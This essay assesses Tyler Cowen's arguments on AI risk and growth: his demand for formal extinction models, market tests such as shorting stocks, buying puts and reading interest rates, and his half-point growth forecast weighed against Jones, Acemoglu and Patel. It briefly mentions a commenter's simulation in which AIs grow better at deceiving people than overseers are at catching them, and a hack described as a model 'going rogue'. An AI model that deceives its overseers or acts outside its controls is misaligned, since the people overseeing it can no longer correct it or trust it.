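Cowen's demand for a model is hard to reconcile with his radical agnosticism, which implies that nobody can build a reliable model of extinction. If so, the lack of one isn't evidence that the risk is low. A commenter under the forum post said that any mathematical model at this stage would be "pretense of knowledge." Epidemiologists, by contrast, had earlier epidemics to learn from, and climate scientists had temperature records. Another commenter had built a small simulation in which alignment improves until AIs become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them, and then collapses. The commenter reported that Cowen agreed it was cool but not actual evidence, an objection that would apply to most models of extinction.

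The demand does have force against someone who puts the chance of doom at 99 percent, since anyone that confident should be able to explain how it would happen, but much less against someone who says 10 percent because they don't know what will happen. Cowen also accepts, in a passage quoted in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, that people can predict the short term, though imperfectly. His later requests are more consistent with that view. In 2026 he asked people worried about AI to estimate the cost of AI-related cyberattacks over the next year or two, as a percentage of GDP.

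### Why aren't the worriers short?

The second test, which requires no theory, is whether people who expect doom hold short positions. To take a short position, an investor borrows an asset, such as a share, sells it and buys it back later, making a profit if the price has fallen. Cowen thinks that they should do this, and few of them do.

Cowen once listed ten answers he had heard from them and called them "first-order wrong." Some people ask why they should have to gamble, say that they don't know how to short or that amateurs shouldn't, or point out that they own no stocks. Some ask whether the market predicted Hitler. Others say they have made money on the chipmaker Nvidia, or expect to make more that way. Still others say that the end may come too suddenly to cash in, that nobody knows the date, that money will be useless, or that things will be great if the world survives. Cowen replied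 to the question about gambling that a short is a hedge for anyone with such beliefs, and left the other answers for readers to rebut.

Some of these excuses hold up when the bet is worked out. Suppose an investor sees a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years and a 90 percent chance that the market triples. She shorts $100 of an index fund. If the market triples, she must pay $300 to buy back what she sold for $100, and she loses $200. If everyone dies, nobody pays her. She loses money in every outcome where the bet can be settled, and that would still be true if she put the chance of extinction at 60 percent. We therefore can't infer from her failure to short whether she believes her own forecast.

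The writer Tom Chivers made this argument in 2026, and Cowen answered it in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026). He told worriers to keep their stocks and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on far out-of-the-money puts, which give the right to sell at a fixed price well below today's and so cost little. He said many bad scenarios pass through "intermediate points of great worry and catastrophe" at which the puts would pay. He suspects that worriers don't buy them because deep down they don't expect things to be that bad.

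This is a better trade than a plain short, but the payoff has to be very large. If half of the investor's extinction scenarios begin with a crash she can profit from, the chance of such a crash is about 0.5 percent a year. If she spends $10,000 a year on puts, they must pay $2 million in the crash, 200 times their annual cost, for her to break even on AI disasters alone. That money is worth less to her if she has only months to spend it. The puts would also pay in an ordinary crash. That makes them a better investment, but buying them is weaker evidence that she expects extinction, since someone who merely thinks AI stocks are overpriced would buy the same ones. Cowen's challenge applies best to people who expect a long, visible run of disasters before extinction.

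In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) wrote that most of the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI safety was bullish, such as buying Nvidia or taking a job at Anthropic for the stock. Some recommended out-of-the-money calls on index funds, which pay only if the market rises a lot. He wrote that worriers and optimists agree that AI will be transformative, and that the opposite view for an investor is "it's all a bubble." He found it a little embarrassing for the worriers that their position was not easier to distinguish from optimism.

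Cowen had already dismissed long positions as "easy bets," because a person can be completely wrong and still earn a normal return. That is true of an index fund, but the calls expire worthless if AI transforms the economy slowly. People who buy them are risking money on their forecast of rapid change, though not on their forecast of extinction.

### What interest rates would show

Economists have a stronger version of the market test. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish developed it in a working paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, which *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) lists among its references. In simplified form, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

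r = ρ + δ + θg.

Here ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. People have less reason to save if they may die soon or expect to be much richer soon, and those who expect to be richer may also want to borrow. Both prospects push the rate up.

With ρ at 1 percent, θ at 1 and growth at 2 percent, r is 3 percent. An extinction risk of 1 percent a year, close to the investor's 10 percent over ten years, raises r to 4 percent. Growth of 10 percent with no extinction risk raises it to 11 percent. Because a boom also raises r, the reply that AI will boom first doesn't work against the interest-rate argument, though it does work against the argument for shorting the market. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) also concludes that interest rates should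 be high if investors expect transformative AI, good or bad.

A believer could also short bonds and profit before anyone dies. If the real yield on a ten-year zero-coupon bond rose from 3 to 11 percent, its price would fall by about 53 percent. The short position would make money as soon as other investors came to expect the boom.

Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 2 percent for most of 2025. Rates that low suggest that investors as a whole did not expect explosive growth soon, but they are much weaker evidence about extinction. The yield was about minus 1 percent in late 2021 and rose mainly because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. That rise was three times what a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction would cause, so other influences on rates could easily hide the effect of a risk that size. People who fear that AI will take their jobs may also save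 more, which pushes rates down. Even where rates do reflect what investors believe, those beliefs may be wrong.

### Insurers and hackers

In September 2026 Cowen checked insurers' share prices for signs that investors feared disaster from AI. Marginal Revolution's *How are the market valuations for the U.S: insurers doing?* (2026) gives figures he got from GPT Pro. Between May 1 and September 3, two funds of American insurance stocks rose 12.0 and 14.1 percent, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 rose 7.3 percent. He asked whether any market prices reflected "a realistic chance of very bad outcomes from advanced AI," though he plainly thought none did, and he linked to advice on shorting the insurers.

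Insurers' stock returns are a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to file a claim. They are a better guide to smaller disasters, but most insurers can raise premiums when policies renew, so a growing danger may even bring them business. Four months of good returns show little more than that investors weren't expecting ruinous insured losses.

His other example, cybersecurity stocks, was more relevant. After the Hugging Face incident in July, a hack he counted as a case of a powerful model "going rogue," the big listed cybersecurity firms lost 8 to 10 percent of their value, but they had recovered most of it by early September. He wrote on Marginal Revolution that the loss should have been larger if the models were about to do something terrible. He anticipated the reply that such prices show nothing, and asked whether worriers would also ignore a fall of 90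 percent, which they surely wouldn't. But it is unclear whether more dangerous AI would lower or raise these firms' share prices, because it makes existing defenses less useful and also makes people buy more defense.

### Moods and movements

Cowen also criticizes the communities behind the worry. One is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. In a talk at St Andrews in December 2022, quoted in New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023), he wondered why fear of AI had become intertwined with fighting malaria. In April 2023 he gave the movement and the related rationalist community "kudos" for their influence, which by their own members' account included a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He therefore called the "Doomsters" the greatest accelerationists in practice. He also warned that talk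 of doomsday would put the national security establishment in charge of AI. The claim that these communities sped up AI is largely fair as history, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

Cowen has long used the term "mood affiliation" for choosing a mood first, such as optimism or gloom, and then the arguments that suit it. In his Free Press column on the Hugging Face hack, he made much the same charge without using the term, writing that people were letting emotion "bypass reason and quantitative estimates." He compared their reaction with what he sees as earlier overreactions, including those to DDT, global warming, Covid and thalidomide. The Covid and global warming examples undercut his first test, because in 2023 he cited Covid and climate change as subjects with proper models. Thalidomide is a strange choice, since the drug harmed thousands of babies abroad, and Americans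 largely escaped because an official at the Food and Drug Administration kept asking for better evidence.

Mood can also affect which evidence optimists notice. Someone who likes progress will remember fire and the printing press, and will notice when insurance stocks rise. Cowen's question about the 90 percent fall can be reversed to ask whether he would have become more worried if insurance stocks had dropped 12 percent. He also wrote in August that a person's shorts "reveal your true soul," while admitting that he is reluctant ever to be net short. By that rule, holding an index fund reveals no more about an optimist's beliefs than about a worrier's. Someone who expects AI to add only half a point a year to growth could bet on that view by selling call options to Yglesias's friends.

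## Why Cowen expects AI to add half a percentage point to growth

Cowen has hardly changed his growth estimate since 2023, although he says AI has improved faster than he expected. In an August 2023 Bloomberg column, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI*, he guessed that advanced AI would raise annual US growth by a quarter to half a percentage point. By late 2024 he was saying half a point. In a New York keynote in May 2026, he forecast growth of 2.5 percent instead of 2 percent, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*.

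The column shows how this compounds. Income per person in the United States was then approaching $80,000. After fifty years it would be

$80,000 × 1.02⁵⁰ ≈ $215,000 with growth of 2 percent, or

$80,000 × 1.025⁵⁰ ≈ $275,000 with growth of 2.5 percent.

In the first year the difference is only $400 a person, which most people wouldn't notice. After fifty years it is $60,000, or 28 percent, but it gets that large only if the boost lasts all fifty years. If growth went back to 2 percent after ten years, income would reach only about $226,000.

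In the keynote Cowen also said that growth of 2.5 percent would make the $39 trillion national debt manageable. If the debt is about as large as a year's GDP, an extra half point of growth lowers the ratio of debt to GDP by about half a percentage point each year, provided interest rates stay the same. But faster growth tends to raise interest rates. If they also rise by half a point, that gain disappears, and the government benefits only to the extent that its spending grows more slowly than the economy.

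In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), his fullest account of the subject, Cowen calls the half-point estimate "very much a guess" and says that we will not get reliable answers about AI from the standard growth models. Yet he demands that people worried about extinction produce a formal model. A forecast close to the historical average needs less defense than a forecast of doom, but he has no model for his number either.

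### Cost disease and human bottlenecks

His first argument is the cost disease, which the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many players as it did in Mozart's day, but their pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity has risen. Sectors with slow productivity growth therefore take a rising share of spending. Cowen estimates that government, healthcare, education and nonprofits make up roughly half of the American economy, and he expects them to adopt AI slowly and use it badly. He once told someone in the AI industry that sitting in on a Faculty Senate meeting would convince them of this.

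A slow half of the economy does not by itself limit the boost to half a percentage point. Suppose productivity in the other half grows 10 percent a year instead of 2, and people keep buying the two halves' output in fixed proportions. The whole economy then grows by almost 6 percent at first, about 4.4 percent after ten years and 3.4 percent after twenty, as the slow half takes up a growing share of the workforce. For overall growth to start at 2.5 percent, productivity growth in the fast half would have to rise by only one percentage point, to 3 percent. Cowen therefore needs other reasons to expect that even willing adopters will gain so little.

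Cowen expects AI's effect on growth to be limited by human bottlenecks, the steps that people or institutions still carry out. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can still approve drugs only at its old rate. In a 2023 column, he added that delays in clinical trials might get worse as the number of new hypotheses grows. Other bottlenecks include energy, slow adopters and workers who hate AI.

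The drug example is persuasive about the number of ideas but less so about their quality. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI doubled the share that succeed, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs, even without FDA reform.

### What the O-ring model implies

Cowen also relies on Michael Kremer's O-ring model, named after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. The model multiplies together the quality of every task in a project, so one badly done task lowers the value of the rest. Cowen expects people to become the weak performers wherever AI does well, and he argues that the extra intelligence of better models will then "largely" go to waste.

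Kremer's multiplication gives a different answer. Suppose AI does nine tasks at quality 0.95 and a person does the tenth at 0.8. Output is

0.95⁹ × 0.8 ≈ 0.50.

If AI's quality rises to 0.99, output rises to 0.73, a gain of almost half, even though the person has not improved. Perfect AI would add only another 0.07, because output can't exceed 0.8. Improving AI therefore adds little only when it is already close to perfect.

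Cowen describes a stricter rule, in which the worst performer sets the result. His example is a basketball team whose opponents keep attacking its weakest defender. Under that rule, output would be 0.8 in all three cases, and better AI would be useless. Most work probably falls between the two rules. Under either one, a firm has good reason to give AI the tenth task as soon as AI can do it better than 0.8. The bottleneck then lasts only if the law requires a person or if customers or staff insist on one.

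### Two percent for 150 years

Cowen's remaining arguments are historical. New technologies usually spread more slowly than even well-informed people expect. Electricity arguably took up to forty years, though he thinks AI will spread faster. He also points out that growth in North America has rarely been far from 2 percent a year, despite enormous changes in technology. He admits he can't explain this, but warns others who can't explain it against confidently predicting growth far from 2 percent.

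This record is also a problem for Cowen's own forecast of an extra half point, which assumes that AI will raise growth more than electricity and computers did. Computing power became about 100 million times cheaper in half a century, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026), yet American growth stayed at about 2 percent. If electricity and computers did not lift growth above its trend, the simplest forecast is that AI won't either. Perhaps an economy needs a great invention every few decades just to keep growing at 2 percent.

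### The debate with Patel

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged most of this when he interviewed Cowen at a conference in 2024. He said that the cost disease works through a shortage of labor, and that AI could supply every barbershop with a thousand times as many workers. Cowen replied that the problem is more general, because when intelligence becomes plentiful, whatever else is scarce limits output and additional intelligence adds less. He said that much of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks reliable clean water, even though the intelligence needed to supply it isn't scarce.

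Patel then treated AI as extra population. In Charles Jones's growth models, more people produce more ideas, so billions of AI workers should cause explosive growth. Cowen rejected those models because he thought they relied too much on one factor. He wasn't sure that doubling the world's population would noticeably change the growth rate, and he mentioned Renaissance Florence, which achieved so much with about 60,000 people. But when Patel asked whether a world with a tenth of the people could have today's economy, Cowen said no, because a shrinking population can destroy an economy even if a growing one doesn't help it much. This doesn't really answer the question, since Patel hadn't asked about a population that shrinks.

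Patel's best example was China, which grew by about 10 percent a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping's reforms, despite bad institutions and plenty of bottlenecks. Cowen answered that China started from an income of about $200 a person. A poor country can grow fast by copying richer ones, but a country at the frontier has nobody to copy. Yet Cowen later compared AI to "some Star Trek technology" that fell into our backyard and that we have to learn to use. China was also learning to use technology that already existed, so his comparison makes rapid growth easier to imagine.

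When Patel said that AIs could build more AIs, Cowen recalled Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, who understood two centuries ago that a growing population runs into diminishing returns. He conceded that they were too pessimistic. Their fixed factor was land, and people later found ways to get far more out of it.

Mowshowitz argued that half a point makes sense only if AI progress largely stalls. He accused Cowen of a "Lump of Intelligence" fallacy, treating the economy as if it could use only a fixed amount of intelligence. He accepted that energy could be a bottleneck, but thought the economy would already have grown a great deal by the time it ran short of energy.

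Cowen says his estimate does not depend on pessimism about the models, and he kept it after calling o3 AGI. He and Mowshowitz disagree about what very capable AI can do without people's cooperation. Cowen is convincing about services that need a license, a vote or a patient's consent, but Mowshowitz is more convincing about software and research, where a company could hand nearly the whole process to AI. Cowen gives no reason why growth in those parts of the economy should be modest.

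### Acemoglu's lower estimate

Cowen's estimate is close to the middle of economists' forecasts. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists predictions of AI's contribution to annual growth that range from 0.07 to about 30 percentage points. The highest comes from a model by the research group Epoch AI, though the model's lead author says he doesn't expect such growth in the United States within ten years. The OECD's estimates of 0.25 to 0.6 points are close to Cowen's.

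The lowest is by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT. He estimated in 2024 that AI could do 20 percent of the tasks in the US economy, that firms would find this profitable for 23 percent of those within ten years, and that they would save 27 percent of the labor cost. Labor makes up a little over half of all costs, so the total saving is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0071,

or 0.71 percent over the decade. This is a gain in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. If we instead assume that AI can do half of all tasks, that 60 percent of those are profitable and that the saving is 30 percent, the same formula gives about 5 percent over ten years, which is Cowen's half point a year. Much of the gap between the two men could therefore come from how many tasks AI can do and how soon firms use it.

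Cowen asked Acemoglu about this in July 2026, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*. Acemoglu said he would now raise his estimate, "but not radically", because the models had advanced faster than he expected but the applications built on them had developed slowly. He thought AI agents might change this within two or three years.

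Cowen replied that the computer boom of 1995 to 1998 had raised productivity growth by at least half a percentage point, and that he would be "shocked" if AI did less. Acemoglu pointed out that companies had been investing in computers for twenty years before that, and that productivity growth over the whole period from the 1970s to 2008 looks much less impressive. The boom also ended. According to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), US labor productivity grew 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 but only 1.6 percent a year since. The 1990s are a good precedent for a few years of faster growth, but not for the fifty years assumed in the $275,000 figure.

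### Jones and the weak links

Cowen told Patel that his views matched those of experts such as Jones, although he rejected Jones's models. Jones has since worked out in detail how bottlenecks limit growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he calls them "weak links" and argues that growth will speed up a lot only when machines have taken over the vast majority of them.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines had infinite productivity in a share s of the economy:

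GDP rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, the scarcest task alone determines output. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited software would raise GDP by only 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti put all the work people do at a computer at a third of GDP. With σ at their preferred 0.3, an unlimited amount of this work would raise GDP by just under a fifth, which would add about half a percentage point a year to growth if spread over 35 years. But if σ were 0.75, it would more than triple GDP.

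They also simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth doesn't reach 2.5 percent until 2075. Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) quoted an earlier version, in which output was 4 percent higher by 2040 and 19 percent higher by 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. An extra half point of growth a year from now on would raise output by about 7 percent by 2040 and 18 percent by 2060. The March version cut the 2060 gain to 13 percent, so Cowen is now slightly more optimistic than this scenario.

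In their other scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, though Jones raised the 2040 figure to 13 percent in slides from May 2026. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner, so *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti regard their two scenarios as extremes and expect something in between. That makes 2.5 percent a plausible forecast for the next decade or so, but a risky one for the next fifty years. In the model, growth explodes if machines eventually do every task, but if people must always do a few percent of the tasks, growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people themselves improve.

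Jones warns that weak links may speed up the harm from AI even as they delay its benefits, since someone who breaks one link can break the chain. The slow growth Cowen expects would therefore not show that AI was safe.

### More code, but not much more software

The best direct evidence for bottlenecks comes from programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180 percent more commits (saved changes to code) and worked on 50 percent more projects, but put out only 30 percent more releases. The number of new apps rose on four app marketplaces, but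 people did not use new apps any more than before.

The study puts the elasticity between AI's output and human effort at 0.25. In Kremer's multiplication it would be 1, so programming is closer to Cowen's rule about the worst performer. Still, autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 percent, and all three generations of tools together raised them by 30 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra intelligence mostly goes to waste. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the gains may be different.

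It is too early to tell from national figures whether Cowen is right. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Over the year to that quarter it grew 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That happens to be half a point above the average since 2007.

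This does not confirm Cowen's prediction. In September the bureau put second-quarter growth at 1.4 percent, Newsroom America reported. By November it had revised the figure to 2.1 percent, according to 金融界's *美国第三季度非农企业每小时产出按年率增3.6%，创一年来最快增速* (2026), a Chinese market report. That revision is larger than the half-point effect Cowen predicts. If productivity growth typically differs from its trend by one percentage point in any year, the average over n years is uncertain by about 1/√n points, and it takes 16 years before half a point is twice the uncertainty. Even then, economists would have to show that AI caused the difference. Growth of 10 percent would stand out much sooner, so the figures already count against anyone who expected explosive growth by now.

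### Jobs

"AI will not bring mass unemployment," Cowen said in the May 2026 keynote. "But it will change most jobs." He had told Patel that he expects full employment "pretty much forever." He reasons that producing more goods and services also creates the income to buy them, and that AI needs people to handle its bottlenecks. On a February EconTalk episode (Hoover Institution, 2026), he predicted more jobs in energy and biomedical trials, and more lawyers to write laws for AI. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) quotes a description of the keynote that adds jobs running experiments and gathering data for AI.

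Cowen thinks the likely losers from AI include Manhattan lawyers, strategy consultants and finance partners, who spent decades collecting elite credentials. He expects the winners to be people who take the initiative with AI, including immigrants and workers in poor countries. On EconTalk he imagined a consulting partner on $1.4 million a year who has to move to Houston to work for an energy company for $300,000. He worries less about the partner's income than about how such an influential group will vote.

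Dario Amodei has predicted that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 20 percent, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. Jones's account of weak links may explain why AI could hurt some workers and help others. Radiologists do much more than read scans, so AI that reads scans can make the rest of their work more valuable. There are more radiologists today, at higher pay, than when Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them. Driving is most of what an Uber driver does, so a self-driving car lowers what he can earn. Cowen's forecast is most likely to hold if most jobs are like the radiologist's.

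Acemoglu told Cowen that when robots took over tasks such as welding and painting, wages fell for the workers who had done them. In his view, overall wages rose after the war largely because technology also created new tasks for people. Cowen answered that machines often create those new tasks too. Acemoglu agreed, but said that nothing guarantees there will be enough of them.

Unemployment that stayed near 10 percent while output kept growing would refute Cowen, as would a long fall in the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs. One bad year for employment would not, since recessions happen without AI. Wages matter as much as either measure. In a simulation by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh that Cunningham summarizes, everyone keeps a job after full automation but wages fall by about 85 percent. Cowen would then be right about unemployment, but he also said on EconTalk that it is hard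 to see how most people could end up worse off. A lasting fall in the typical worker's real pay while productivity rose would be strong evidence against that claim.
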